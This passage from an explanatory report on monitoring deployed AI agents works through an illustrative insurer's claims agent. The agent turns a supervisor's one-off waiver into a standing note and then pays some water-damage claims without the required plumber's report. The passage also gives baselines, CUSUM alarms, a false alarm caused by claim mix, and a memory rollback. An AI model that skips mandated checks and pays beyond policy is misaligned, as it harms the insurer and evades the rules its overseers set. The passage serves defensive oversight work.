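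**5. Re-anchoring**, which reminds the agent of its role or rules, takes the least effort and is the least reliable. The reminder that Ding and colleagues tested restored tone but improved format no more than an irrelevant exchange did, and reminders slowed the students' drift by about a quarter. Kang and colleagues added a paragraph telling the agent to hold to its documented identity after a model change, and compliance did not clearly improve in any of the three models. Re-anchoring suits faults of style and can serve as a stopgap while the deployer prepares a better fix.

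### A claims agent over thirty days

Every number in this example is illustrative. An insurer's agent handles 200 claims a day on a rented model. It keeps notes between sessions and may pay claims up to €2,000 without approval. Before launch, the insurer saves a copy of the agent and runs 60 old claims with known right answers through it 40 times. Every night it runs the same 60 claims on a discarded copy of the live agent. It also plants 30 facts in the agent's early records and tests recall of them. These are the baselines and alarm rules:

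| Signal | Normal | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Model name, prompts, answers to test calls of each tool | Same as at launch | Any unexplained difference |
| Average steps per claim, daily | 14.0, standard deviation 0.5 | Outside 12.5 to 15.5 |
| Recall of 30 planted facts, nightly | 29 right, standard deviation 0.8 | 26 or fewer |
| Test claims handled correctly, nightly | 57 of 60, standard deviation 1.5 | CUSUM above 5, with an allowance of 0.5 |

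**The false alarm.** On day 9, the average number of steps jumps to 16.0, four standard deviations above normal. An analyst splits the claims by type. Storm claims still take 20 steps and other claims 12, as at launch, but a hailstorm has raised the share of storm claims from 25% to 50%:

$$0.75 \times 12 + 0.25 \times 20 = 14, \qquad 0.5 \times 12 + 0.5 \times 20 = 16.$$

The night's test claims came out at 57, so the analyst leaves the agent unchanged and replaces the single baseline with one for each type of claim. Resetting the agent would have discarded its notes for no benefit.

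**The real alarm.** The insurer requires a plumber's report before it pays for water damage. At noon on day 17, a supervisor waives the report for one customer whose plumber has gone out of business. The agent writes a note that water-damage claims no longer need a report, and it begins to skip the check on about a third of them. The nightly tests, which include 12 water-damage claims, now go as follows:

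| Night | Correct out of 60 | Standard deviations below normal | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 57 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 17 | 53 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| 18 | 54 | 2.0 | 3.7 |
| 19 | 53 | 2.7 | 5.8 |

The alarm goes off on night 19. An alarm set at three standard deviations below normal would not have gone off, because it would have required a score of 52 or lower. The other signals don't trigger an alarm either, since the agent recalls the planted facts as well as before, and skipping one check on a few claims barely changes the average number of steps.

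The insurer immediately sends all water-damage payments to staff for approval. On day 20, an analyst runs the test claims five times each on a copy of the live agent and the copy from launch. The live copy averages 53.2 and the launch copy 57.0, a gap of about four standard errors, and nearly all the extra errors concern water damage. The model and tools are therefore sound, and the fault is in the notes. The memory saved on night 16 passes and the one from night 17 fails, so the analyst has eleven new notes to read.

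The insurer starts a new session from the night-16 memory, because deleting only the wrong note would leave two later ones that rely on it. It reloads the status of open claims from the claims database and adds later notes only after a person has checked them. Five more runs average 56.8, and the agent resumes payments on day 21.

Staff then re-examine the 50 water-damage claims that the agent decided between noon on day 17 and the end of day 19. They find 16 payments without a report, three of which the insurer should have refused. By the time of a monthly audit on day 30, the agent would have decided about 270 water-damage claims since noon on day 17.

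The alarm still did not come before the first wrong payment. To prevent another, the insurer changes the payment tool so that it rejects any water-damage claim that lacks a report, unless a supervisor has waived the requirement for that claim. This rule would have blocked the first wrong payment on day 17, but nobody had thought of it before the alarm.

The nightly tests add about 30% to the agent's computing bill, if a test claim costs as much as a real one. Testing every third night would cut that to 10%, but three low scores would have taken four to six days longer to collect, while the agent handled 20 water-damage claims a day.
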